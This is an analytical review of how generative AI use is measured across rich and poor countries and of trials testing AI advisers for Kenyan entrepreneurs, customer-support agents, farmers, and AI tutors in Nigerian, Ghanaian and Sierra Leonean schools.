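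Compared with official surveys in Spain and Brazil, Microsoft's figures seem to overstate the gap in generative AI use between the two countries considerably. Spain's survey found that 37.9% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI, close to Microsoft's 39.7% for working-age Spaniards. In Brazil, Microsoft's rate is only about half the survey's. Use is 2.6 times as common in Spain as in Brazil according to Microsoft, but about 1.4 times as common according to the surveys. The Spanish question may have covered a shorter period, but counting only monthly users in Brazil would raise the surveys' ratio only to about 1.8.

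A comparison with the United States also suggests that Microsoft's data undercount use in Brazil, but it is weaker evidence. A Pew Research Center survey cited by Liu and colleagues found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025, while about 26% of Brazilians aged 16 and over had used any generative AI tool. The American share is 1.3 times the Brazilian share, compared with 1.7 times in Microsoft's data. Including Americans who had used only other tools would raise the first ratio and bring it closer to Microsoft's.

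The largest undercount is probably in China. According to Kemp, China's official internet agency, CNNIC, reported that the number of generative AI users there grew by more than 350 million in 2025, or over 140%, which implies about 600 million by December. (Kemp calls this 42.8% of internet users, but it is 42.8% of the whole population.) Microsoft's rate for the second half of 2025 implies only about 160 million working-age users. CNNIC's definition is broader, since it includes assistants built into phones. But about a third of its users, or 200 million people, used web versions of AI tools, which is already more than Microsoft's total.

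Correcting China's figure would change the average for the whole Global South. More than a quarter of CNNIC's users are under 20. Excluding all of them gives a rate of roughly 45% of China's working-age population, compared with Microsoft's 16.3%. With that rate for China, the Southern average for the second half of 2025 would rise from 14.1% to about 21%, and the ratio of North to South would fall from 1.75 to about 1.2. Correcting any undercount in the North would raise the ratio again. The correction for China gives no information about Kenya or Indonesia, whose own figures would stay the same.

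GWI's panel can't provide the same kind of test, as its six highest-ranked countries for ChatGPT use show.

| Country | GWI: internet users who used ChatGPT in the past month | Microsoft: connected population using any of 19 AI services | GWI's rate divided by Microsoft's |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 44.7% | About 59% | 0.8 |
| Israel | 49.0% | 38.0% | 1.3 |
| Philippines | 42.4% | 20.2% | 2.1 |
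| Kenya | 49.5% | 21.7% | 2.3 |
| Malaysia | 48.4% | 18.6% | 2.6 |
| Brazil | 49.1% | 18.3% | 2.7 |

The ratio is much higher in the four middle-income countries than in the two rich ones. A larger undercount by Microsoft in developing countries would produce this pattern, but so would a panel that overstates use more in those countries. In Brazil, the household survey suggests that both are happening.

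### Channels that the statistics miss

The argument that traffic data undercount people in developing countries is older than ChatGPT. GWI's *The Missing Billion* (2014) argued that people in fast-growing markets were badly under-represented in automatically collected data because they were more likely to use virtual private networks (VPNs), shared devices or only a phone. GWI sells surveys that compete with such data, but the argument is reasonable. The next table applies it to generative AI.

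| Channel | Website visits | Microsoft's estimates | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant inside WhatsApp | Miss it | Miss it | Count it if people recognise it as AI |
| AI answers in search results | Miss them | Miss them | Depends on the question |
| Phone apps | Mostly miss them | Infer them from computer use | Count them |
| Voice services on basic phones | Miss them | Miss them | Missed if only internet users are asked |
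| Shared devices and accounts | Count several people as one | Count several people as one | Count each person |
| VPNs | Can assign use to the wrong country | Effect unclear | Unaffected |
| DeepSeek | Missed by counts of ChatGPT alone | Count it | Count it if the question covers all tools |
| Models run on a user's own computer | Miss them | Miss them | Count them if the question covers all tools |

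Most people in Cetic.br's online panel who had used WhatsApp's assistant had also used ChatGPT. At most 11% of the panel had used AI tools but not ChatGPT, so counting only ChatGPT users would miss no more than about one in five AI users.

Counting only ChatGPT users misses a larger share of generative AI users among people who go online only by phone. Half of this group had used generative AI and 36% had used ChatGPT, so the count would miss about 28% of the group's generative AI users. This is some of the best evidence that the undercount is larger in poorer countries, where more people have only a phone. But correcting for an undercount of this size would raise a measured rate by less than half, for example from 10% to about 14%.

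Meta AI is available in rich countries too, in WhatsApp and Meta's other apps. Counting it would narrow the measured gap only if more people in poor countries than in rich ones use it as their only chatbot.

**Search.** Kemp notes that Google puts AI summaries above its search results and that 79% of online adults use a search engine each month. Counting everyone who sees a summary would make most internet users AI users. If the 79% applied everywhere, the ratio of AI use rates between North and South would equal the ratio of their internet use rates, about 1.4. But a person who looks up a bus timetable and gets an AI summary hasn't asked for it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella separate such encounters from deliberate use of a chatbot. This distinction matters because only deliberate use shows that people want the tool.

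Phone apps are the largest channel with good numbers. According to Similarweb data cited by Kemp, ChatGPT's phone apps had 592 million monthly users in February 2026, and its website had 460 million visitors. If ChatGPT had 1.15 billion monthly users, the website reached only about 40% of them.

Apps probably account for a larger share of generative AI use in developing countries than in rich ones. In China, 86% of generative AI users use phone apps and 34% use web versions, according to CNNIC. India's share of AI app downloads was about twice its share of visits to ChatGPT's website. Neither country is a good guide to Tanzania, so evidence from African countries would be more useful.

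App use may also explain why companies disagree about the trend. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania are catching up with early adopters, while Microsoft reports a widening gap. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the number of visitors to ChatGPT's website fell by more than 5% while the number of app users grew. If new users in poorer countries mostly choose the app, website data could show a widening gap while the true gap narrows. OpenAI's published growth rates and rankings aren't enough to confirm this.

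Ask Viamo Anything is a voice service that lets people ask an AI system questions from a basic phone, without an internet connection. Website data, telemetry and online panels miss its users, as would a household survey that, like Brazil's, reports AI use only among internet users. Because the service's users live almost entirely in poorer countries, leaving them out makes the gap between rich and poor countries look wider. But to raise Kenya's rate of AI use by one percentage point, voice services would need more than 300,000 regular users there who don't already use another AI tool.

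**Sharing.** In April 2025, the average ChatGPT user in low-income countries made 12.4 visits, compared with about eight elsewhere. Their visits also lasted longer, at over 20 minutes compared with about 15 in high-income countries, so each apparent user spent about twice as much time on the site. If all the extra time came from other people using the same device, the share of internet users who use ChatGPT would roughly double, from 0.7% to 1.4%. The share in high-income countries was 24%, so sharing could be common and still explain very little of the gap.

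VPNs cause errors that matter for China, Russia and Iran, but much less for Brazil, Kenya or Indonesia, where ChatGPT is freely available. These errors don't change the world total.

**Chinese and locally run models.** Leaving out DeepSeek hardly affects comparisons between income groups. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that, outside China, high-income countries made about 55% of visits to DeepSeek in April 2025, upper-middle-income countries 25% and lower-middle-income countries 20%. The equivalent shares for ChatGPT were 59%, 22% and 19%. DeepSeek's phone app had lost almost 40% of its monthly users by February 2026, according to Kemp. Leaving out Doubao and other services used mainly in China affects China's figure much more.

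Some people and firms download a model and run it on their own machines, so their use doesn't appear in web traffic. This requires a fairly powerful computer, so the uncounted use is probably greater in rich countries than in poor ones.

### Reasons some figures are too high

The highest estimates for developing countries come from paid online panels. GWI's *Sample composition* explains that where few people are online, internet users tend to be richer, younger, better educated and more urban than everyone else. People who join paid panels are unusual even among internet users. GWI's definition of an internet user in Kenya also includes anyone who owns a smartphone, so it is unclear which population its Kenyan rate describes.

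Age also affects the rankings. In 2024, GWI began surveying people over 64, but only in Canada, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Older people use AI less, so including them lowers the rates of these rich places, though only modestly. GWI found that 62.8% of online adults in Britain had used some form of AI in the past month. If a fifth of those adults were over 64 and 45% of that older group used AI, the rate for younger adults would be about 67%, still far below Kenya's 97.5%.

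Even if Kenya's 97.5% is accurate, it doesn't show that Kenyans use AI more than Americans, because it covers only the 36% or so of Kenyans who are online. Users are therefore about 35% of Kenya's population, compared with 67% in the United States, where the rate is 71.5% and about 94% of people are online. Both countries' figures also include AI features inside programs such as Microsoft Office and Canva. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* (2026) adds that the figures measure use, not depth of engagement.

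The best argument for GWI's figures is their world total. In late 2025 its panel implied 1.03 billion monthly ChatGPT users aged 16 and over in 54 markets, close to the 1.15 billion that Kemp derived from OpenAI's count. If the panel doubled use everywhere, the totals wouldn't be so close. The panel could still overstate use in Brazil and understate it elsewhere, or OpenAI could be counting some people twice. But the match is a reason not to dismiss the panel completely, and makes it more plausible that use in Brazil was well above 32% of internet users in late 2025.

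GWI's results also vary more within Africa than a simple bias would explain. In Morocco, 82.3% of internet users aged 16 to 24 had used ChatGPT in the past month, compared with 31.9% in Ghana and 45.9% in the United States. Either actual use differs that much between African countries, or GWI reaches very different kinds of young people in each.

Microsoft may also be overestimating use in some of the poorest countries. Brazil and Kenya have their own estimates, but Microsoft gives the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours a regional average of 7.0%. That would mean nearly four million users in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while Semrush's data show only 0.7 million ChatGPT users in all low-income countries combined. Semrush probably misses many people there, but Microsoft's floor for countries with few computers could easily account for much of the difference.

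In website counts and surveys, a person who tries a chatbot once in the period counts as a user. These measures therefore overstate how many people use AI habitually, probably more so in poorer groups. In Brazil, AI users in the poorest classes were about half as likely as those in the richest to use the tools daily. Two countries with the same measured use rate could differ widely in how often their users turn to AI.

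Much use in rich countries also goes uncounted. Our World in Data notes that Microsoft's measure leaves out AI features built into office programs and company systems. Liu and colleagues' data also leave out companies that connect AI models to their own software. An insurance clerk in Toronto who drafts letters all day with an assistant in the company's word processor may appear in neither source. Employers in rich countries buy more of these systems, which weakens the claim that the undercount is larger in poor countries.

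### How far each claim holds

There is strong evidence that common measures understate the level of generative AI use. Website counts miss most of ChatGPT's monthly users, and Microsoft's world total is too small to be consistent with OpenAI's and China's figures.

There is moderately strong evidence that Microsoft and the World Bank overstate the gap in AI use between rich countries and some large middle-income ones. For Microsoft, the best evidence is the household surveys in Brazil and Spain and CNNIC's count in China. For the World Bank's website data, it is OpenAI's figure of 100 million weekly users in India. This evidence covers only three middle-income countries, but Brazil, China and India together have well over a third of the world's people.

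The claim that use is undercounted is unproven for low-income countries and most of sub-Saharan Africa. Some use there through WhatsApp, phone apps and voice services must go uncounted, but Microsoft's floor and regional averages may add more users than are missed. Most people in low-income countries are offline, so no plausible correction would bring the share of the population using generative AI close to the level in rich countries. Kemp's suggestion that people in poorer countries are ahead depends on online panels, which the Brazilian household survey gives good reason to distrust.

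The most useful new evidence would be a face-to-face survey that asks the same questions in rich and poor countries. Interviewers could ask everyone, including people who are offline, whether they had typed or spoken a question to ChatGPT, Gemini, the assistant in WhatsApp or a telephone service in the past month. They could also ask whether people had used someone else's phone or account to do so. The survey wouldn't need to be large, because with 1,500 Kenyans the margin of error would be about three percentage points, small enough to tell Microsoft's 8% from GWI's 18%.

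OpenAI, Google and Meta could answer part of the question sooner by publishing their monthly users by country, divided into website, app and messaging users. Adding the companies' totals would count many people twice, but the split would show whether website data miss a larger share of users in Kenya than in Spain. A smaller study could ask volunteers in both countries to let an app record which AI tools they open, then compare the records with their survey answers to see how many use WhatsApp's assistant but say they have never used AI.

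## Trials and studies at work

People who choose to use a chatbot tend to be better educated and better connected than those who don't, so they might have earned more anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by giving the tool to people chosen by chance and comparing them with the rest.

Two studies found nearly opposite patterns in who benefits from AI. In a randomised trial in Kenya, an AI adviser seems to have helped successful business owners and harmed struggling ones. In a non-randomised study of customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, an AI assistant helped the weakest workers most and did little for the best.

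### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 business owners across Kenya in 2023 through an advertisement on Meta's platforms. Most farmed or sold food or clothes. Their average monthly profit was 19,550 shillings, about $140.

The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners from this group a WhatsApp contact that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its instructions were to act as a mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. It could reply in the language of the question, but the instructions called for simple English. The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, and the researchers found no sign that the owners used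 them.

Owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month, three times before the adviser was introduced and four times over roughly the next three months. The researchers combined these figures into one index of performance.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among owners above the median, those with the adviser did over 15% better. (In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues put the loss at about 8%.)

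The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After a correction for testing several effects at once, the p-value (the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the adviser made no difference) was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. Before the correction, the p-value for the gain was 0.07, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1% to 31%.

According to the online appendix, the median owner with access sent the adviser only about 60 words in total, which is very little use to change business performance by 10% or 15%. A single good or bad idea could affect a small shop that much, but such light use is a reason to repeat the study.

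Among owners without the adviser, 38% already used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the trial compares a purpose-built adviser with whatever AI owners were already using, rather than with no AI. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% of owners had never used generative AI. The two figures can't both be right. The 38% comes from the appendix, which is the better source because it breaks the survey data down by group.

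### Which advice owners followed

The successful and struggling owners sent similar numbers of messages, asked about similar topics and received similar advice. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Otis and colleagues conclude that the two groups differed in which suggestions they acted on.

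Struggling owners were more likely to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more. These steps often brought in too few new customers to pay for themselves. Successful owners more often chose ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

The World Bank's account of the mechanism is that high performers used the chatbot to gather more tailored advice, but the trial found no such difference in the advice itself. Teaching users of a similar service to write better questions wouldn't help much if the problem is choosing among the answers.

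The explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result. The researchers had planned to look for changes in seven areas, including management practices, innovation and use of technology, but found no consistent pattern in any of them. They then turned to the text of the conversations and the owners' descriptions of what they had changed.

The explanation also doesn't fit every case neatly. One milk seller in the struggling group had raised prices when a supplier did, and lost customers. The adviser suggested discounts and loyalty schemes, but also new products to sell alongside milk. The seller tried yoghurt, a fairly specific idea, but it failed.

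A shortage of money could also explain part of the difference. An owner with no savings can cut prices but can't buy gaming equipment. If that is why struggling owners chose the generic advice, a small loan might help them more than training in how to judge AI's suggestions.

### An assistant for customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. About 80% of them worked in the Philippines. The customers were small businesses in the United States, so all the work was in English.

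The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It used a GPT model that its developer had trained further on the company's past chats, with the best agents' conversations marked. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could ignore or edit its suggestions.

This study was not a randomised trial, although the World Bank lists it as one. Agents got access to the assistant at different times because only two people ran the training sessions and the company had bought a limited number of licences. The researchers compared each agent's change in output with the change among colleagues who didn't have it at that point. If an agent goes from 2.0 solved problems an hour to 2.5 after getting the assistant, while colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect is 0.3 problems an hour.

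Agents solved 0.30 more problems an hour, an increase of 15%. They finished each chat faster and handled more chats at once, and customers were about as satisfied as before.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could bias the estimate if they favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues redid the estimate using the date when an agent's whole team began to get access, and found a larger effect, of 0.55 problems an hour. A small pilot that chose agents at random also gave effects similar to the main ones, though only 22 agents in it got the assistant. The 15% covers only some of the agents, because subcontractors didn't consistently record whether agents had solved the customer's problem.

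The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents and zero for the most skilled fifth. Among the best agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

Some of the agents' improvement seems to come from learning. When the assistant broke down for a few minutes or hours, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it. The improvement was largest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely. These estimates are imprecise because breakdowns were rare.

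### Better English, or the assistant's English?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents' messages became easier to understand and more like those of a native speaker of American English, especially in the Philippines. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to score the messages on a five-point scale. Scores were already high before the agents got the assistant, with the middle half of agents between 4.26 and 4.65 for native fluency.

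The researchers describe this as an improvement in the agents' language skills, but the scores alone can't show that. Agents used an average of 38% of the assistant's suggestions, either copying them or typing something very similar. A copied message will score well even if the agent's English hasn't changed. Scoring only the messages agents wrote while the assistant was down would be a better test.

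Whether the workers' own English improved or the AI supplied the better English may not matter to an outsourcing company, since the customer sees better English either way. It matters more to a worker in Manila who hopes to use better English in another job. The result also provides little evidence about people who speak English badly, because Filipino support agents have already passed an employer's English test.

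Results from workplaces that use languages other than English would be more informative for Latin America or Indonesia. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a field experiment in which some of its customer-service agents got a generative AI assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a company survey five months later, the agents rated faster replies as the assistant's most useful benefit. This fits the gain in speed in the American company's data, although it is the agents' own opinion, given to their employer.

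### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kenyan business owners | Customer-support agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Running a business | Answering technical questions |
| Average effect | None detectable | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Weakest performers | Nearly 10% worse (bottom half) | 36% better (bottom fifth) |
| Strongest performers | Over 15% better, uncertain (top half) | No gain (top fifth) |

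The studies' results probably differ mostly because the tasks differ. In customer support, agents had already solved common problems such as failed logins many times, and the AI assistant had been trained on the best agents' work. A weak agent who copied its suggestion would therefore usually give a good answer.

The Kenyan adviser had no comparable record of which decisions had made Kenyan shops profitable. It gave both good and bad suggestions, and the owner had to tell them apart. A support agent also finds out within minutes whether a suggestion worked, while an owner who cuts prices may not know for weeks.

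Other studies support this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite experiments with writing tasks, a law exam and consulting problems in which AI helped weaker participants most. In the consulting experiment, access to GPT-4 improved consultants' work on tasks the model could do but could worsen their work on tasks it couldn't.

The two studies also define weak performers differently. The weakest support agents did the same job as everyone else, but more slowly or less well, and an AI assistant can pass on their colleagues' skill. The weaker Kenyan businesses were those with lower revenue and profit. Bad decisions can cause that, but so, just as easily, can a bad location or a lack of capital, which an AI assistant can't fix.

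Researchers could test these explanations by giving some owners an open-ended adviser and others a tool for one narrow job, such as writing advertisements or keeping accounts. If struggling owners gained from the narrow tool but did worse with the adviser, the type of task would probably explain the difference.

### Farmers

Claims about AI advice for farmers are larger than those about AI advice for shops, but the evidence is weaker. The need for farming advice is clear in Nigeria, where one government farm adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, according to the World Bank.

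The World Bank reports that farmers using Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it. Their profits were 2.7 to 4.7 times what they had been before. The Bank warns that farmers who sign up may be better managers or find it easier to buy fertiliser. If the most productive farmers in a village are the first to join, their yields could be 1.4 times their neighbours' even if the service did nothing. Comparing profits before and after avoids that problem, but a year of good rain or high crop prices also raises profits for everyone.

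The Bank also cites a 38% increase in wheat yields in Ethiopia, where more than 50,000 farmers received fertiliser advice for their own plots instead of a standard recommendation. This may show that plot-specific advice is valuable, but it doesn't show whether farmers need a chatbot to receive it.

Studies of chatbots themselves have mostly measured whether farmers like them. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, which farmers could use by voice in several languages. In a study of 800 farmers, the services had a net promoter score of about 60, which is the percentage who would recommend a service minus the percentage who wouldn't. The farmers were clearly satisfied, but they could be just as satisfied with friendly advice that didn't improve their harvests.

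In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026) asked 36 farmers about a service in which human advisers check the AI's answers. Most estimated that it had saved most of their crop yields, but there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The farmers' requests to ask questions by voice and to use local languages such as Twi are more useful evidence.

*Kissan-Dost* (2026) tested a WhatsApp chatbot that draws on sensors in farmers' fields. Farmers had a dashboard of the sensor data for 15 days, then the chatbot for 15 days. They had largely stopped using the dashboard by its second week but used the chatbot nearly every day. This suggests that WhatsApp is a good way to reach farmers, though everyone got the chatbot last and for only two weeks, so the novelty may not have worn off.

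The evidence is much better for older forms of digital advice than for AI services. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* reports more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries of services such as text messages, recorded calls and videos. Combined, the trials show higher crop yields, but text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso had limited effects. AI services could do better because they answer each farmer's own questions, or worse because they sometimes give wrong answers.

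The earlier trials also show how large a convincing test may need to be. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised access to one phone service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Yields vary so much with rain, soil and pests that a trial with a few dozen farmers could easily miss a real gain of 5%, or find one that isn't there.

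### New firms in China

The Kenyan trial included only people who already ran a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used registration records for 12.8 million new Chinese firms to study whether generative AI encourages people to start a business. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of new firms rose more in places that already had strong AI skills. Small firms and first-time founders accounted for all the increase.

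This result seems more hopeful for inexperienced owners than the Kenyan one, but the two are compatible, because AI could make a business easier to start without making it more likely to succeed.

The Chinese study is also not a trial, and its timing makes the results harder to interpret. Founders who used AI mostly had to rely on local chatbots, which came out later than ChatGPT. China also lifted most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and cities with many AI specialists may have recovered faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

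Studies cited by the World Bank find that, among established Chinese firms, AI raised productivity most in large firms and those that were already productive. This resembles the Kenyan pattern, but the Chinese evidence is not experimental.

### What registered trials will test

Several research teams have registered trials that should give better answers. Registering a trial means publishing its plan, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

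*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* may be the most useful study for farming. It covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, and will measure how access to a chatbot called Farmer.Chat affects farmers' knowledge, yields and household income over two growing seasons. In another Kenyan project, J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, AI advises farmers and coordinates their dealings with small rural businesses. The pilot tests both functions together. The full trial will add a group that gets only the advice, so researchers can separate the effect of the advice from that of the coordination.

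*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* describes a trial in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. Farmers get advice in the local language, with English as an option. Because all of them can use the AI tool, the trial can show which way of presenting advice works best, but not whether farmers with the tool do better than farmers without it.

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. The trial resembles the Kenyan one but focuses on understanding customers and increasing demand, so it could show whether a narrower adviser avoids harming weaker businesses. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* runs until July 2027. It is especially valuable because an estimated 93% of Indonesian firms are informal, and the World Bank's survey of firms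 and most workplace studies leave out such firms.

*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), led from a Chilean university, tests a short online course that introduces generative AI and also teaches marketing and stock-keeping. Without a group that took only the business lessons, the researchers won't be able to tell whether AI contributed to any rise in the owners' profits.

### Older models, short trials and rivals

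The customer-support assistant dates from 2020 and the Kenyan adviser from 2023. Today's models are much better and might give fewer harmful suggestions, which would help struggling owners most. But even a very good model can't determine whether a shop can afford a discount without information about the shop's costs. The Kenyan study suggests giving AI advisers more of this information, such as a business's accounts.

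The Kenyan trial also ended too soon to show lasting effects. A discount that lowers profits for two months can still pay off if new customers keep coming back, and a new product that sells well at first can later fail. The support study followed few agents for more than five months after they got the assistant.

Participants in the Kenyan trial were younger and more educated than the country's typical business owner. Their average age was 26, and 90% had at least started college. The researchers also dropped anyone who didn't complete the first three surveys. Older owners with less schooling might ignore the adviser, or follow its advice with less scrutiny.

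The support study has no data on wages or hiring. Managers estimated that bonuses, which depend partly on speed, made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. Faster agents would therefore earn more at first, but the company could respond by raising its targets or employing fewer people.

When AI advice helps one business, it may do so by taking customers from another. Suppose AI advice brings a food stall 20 extra customers a week, 15 of whom used to eat at the stall next door. A trial would record a gain of 20, although the street as a whole has gained only five. Because Otis and colleagues drew their sample from all over Kenya, few participants are likely to have competed with each other. This makes the comparison between the two groups fairer, but the trial did not measure any losses among neighbouring shops.

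Wider use could also change the effects. If every stall follows the same advice to cut prices, they may all earn less while their customers pay less. To measure this, researchers could choose markets at random, offer the adviser to half the stallholders in those markets and to nobody in the others, then compare the stallholders without it in both groups. They would need to record prices as well as profits to see how much of the owners' lost profit went to customers through lower prices.

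## Trials in schools and clinics

Schoolwork is one of the main uses of chatbots in poorer countries, but a pupil who uses ChatGPT may learn more or just finish the homework sooner. Likewise, a clinician with an AI assistant may write better notes without making patients healthier. Trials in Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone, Türkiye and Kenya have measured some of these effects.

### Standard deviations and years of schooling

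Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), because each trial uses its own test. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose pupils average 50 marks out of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds score between 30 and 70. A programme that adds six marks has an effect of 0.3 SD, which would move an average pupil above 62% of pupils without the programme.

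If the pupils' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same six marks would be 0.6 SD. Effects from different tests and groups are therefore only roughly comparable. One benchmark is the median effect of 0.10 SD in randomised trials of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries, from a review cited in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025).

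Because few people think in standard deviations, researchers often convert them:

years of schooling = effect in SD ÷ SD that pupils normally gain in a year

De Simone and colleagues tested an after-school programme in Nigeria. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues evaluated the mathematics tutor Rori in Ghana in *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024). Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone, and Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* converts that result into years of learning.

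| Trial | Effect | Published conversion | Implied gain in a normal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, mathematics | 0.36 SD | About 1 year | 0.36 SD |
| Nigeria, English | 0.24 SD | 1.5 years | 0.16 SD |
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | 0.26 SD | 1.2 to 1.7 years | 0.15 to 0.22 SD |

The Ghanaian effect is the largest but is converted into the fewest years of learning. At the Nigerian conversion rate, it would equal about 2.3 years. Henkel and colleagues use two rates in the same paper, since they also equate 0.28 SD from an older teaching method with 1.5 years.

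The formula also inflates results where schooling is poor, because the less pupils normally learn in a year, the more "years" a given gain is worth. De Simone and colleagues also give a figure of two years for their six-week programme, but this is for a total score that includes questions about AI and computers. When they convert the English gain into years of schooling in a top-performing system, it is 0.3 years if the benefit lasts one year and 0.9 if it lasts three. The effect in standard deviations is a safer guide than any of these conversions.

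### A GPT-4 tutor after school in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial took place in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Edo State, in June and July 2024. De Simone and colleagues held a lottery among first-year senior secondary pupils who had signed up, most of them about 15 years old. The 657 pupils selected could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school, while the other 671 had only their normal lessons. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt to make the chatbot act as a tutor, then walked round the room to keep them on task.

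Pupils offered a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English on the trial's own test and 0.21 SD higher on the school's ordinary English exam. The exam result is more convincing because the schools ran the exam independently and it covered topics outside the programme.

But besides a chatbot, the winners got up to 18 extra hours of study, a trained teacher and a computer. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher explains the gain, because human tutoring usually has little effect in large groups and these sessions had about 30 pupils. Their argument is reasonable, but six weeks of supervised English exercises without AI might also have raised scores. A third group with the same teachers and hours but only textbooks would have helped settle the question.

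Only about 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. The gain remains after a cautious adjustment for the missing pupils, but it depends heavily on one large school, Idia College, which had about a third of the sample. Without that school, the effect on the total score falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is no longer clearly different from zero. The programme probably worked much better at Idia College than elsewhere. The researchers attribute the change to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample mainly makes an estimate less certain rather than lower.

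San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank by rerunning the code, and they reproduced every table and figure. This makes calculation errors unlikely, but it can't fix problems with the sample.

The study had no later test of whether the gain lasted. The paper forecasts that a full school year of sessions would add between 1.2 and 2.2 SD. The higher figure comes from multiplying 0.031 SD per session by 72 sessions, although no pupil could attend more than 12. An effect of 2.2 SD would put the average pupil ahead of almost 99% of pupils without the programme, which is hard to believe.

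Pupils with better marks and from better-off homes gained more, though the others gained too. The pattern among Kenyan business owners was similar but stronger. The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and each additional pupil would cost about $9.

### Rori in Ghana

Rising Academies, the school network that makes Rori, tested it in 11 of its own schools. In five, chosen at random, pupils got a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall to use Rori through WhatsApp. Pupils in all 11 schools took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Scores rose by 5.1 questions in the schools with Rori and by 2.1 in the others.

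Rori generated little of its lesson content. It took pupils through a fixed curriculum of more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. Pupils who got stuck received a hint and then a worked solution. Rori used language models mainly to interpret what pupils typed and to chat with them about their goals and study habits. The trial is therefore better evidence for structured practice by phone than for using ChatGPT as a teacher.

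It also compares pupils who had a phone and an extra hour of mathematics practice each week with pupils who had neither, so a printed workbook used in the same hour might have produced part of the gain.

The published p-value of under 0.001 overstates the certainty of the result. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools to the two groups but analysed 477 pupils as if they had assigned each one separately. Pupils in the same school share teachers, so their scores tend to be similar. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in progress, the 95% confidence interval for the three-question advantage would run from about zero to six questions.

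The schools with Rori also lost more pupils between the two tests, about 30% compared with 20% in the other schools. Pupils who dropped out had started with lower scores. If they would also have learned less, their absence makes Rori look more effective than it was.

Rori's main attraction is its low price, about $5 a year for each additional pupil. It works on basic phones with slow connections and needs no extra teachers. Even a much smaller effect could justify the cost. The researchers did not test whether pupils kept their advantage after they stopped using Rori.

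### Gemini during lessons in Sierra Leone

The trial in Sierra Leone deals better with extra teaching time. Google and Fab AI randomly chose 24 of 48 junior secondary mathematics classes, which had 1,763 pupils in total. Teachers in the chosen classes used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which coaches pupils through problems, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes carried on as usual.

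Gemini replaced ordinary lessons, so most of the 0.26 SD gain probably didn't come from extra hours. Some of it may have, since Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reports that the average pupil used the tool for 15 hours, and the plan called for 12. The trial also doesn't separate Gemini's help from the novelty of working on a computer.

The published p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. About 81% of pupils took both tests, judging by the sample sizes in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the plan in advance.

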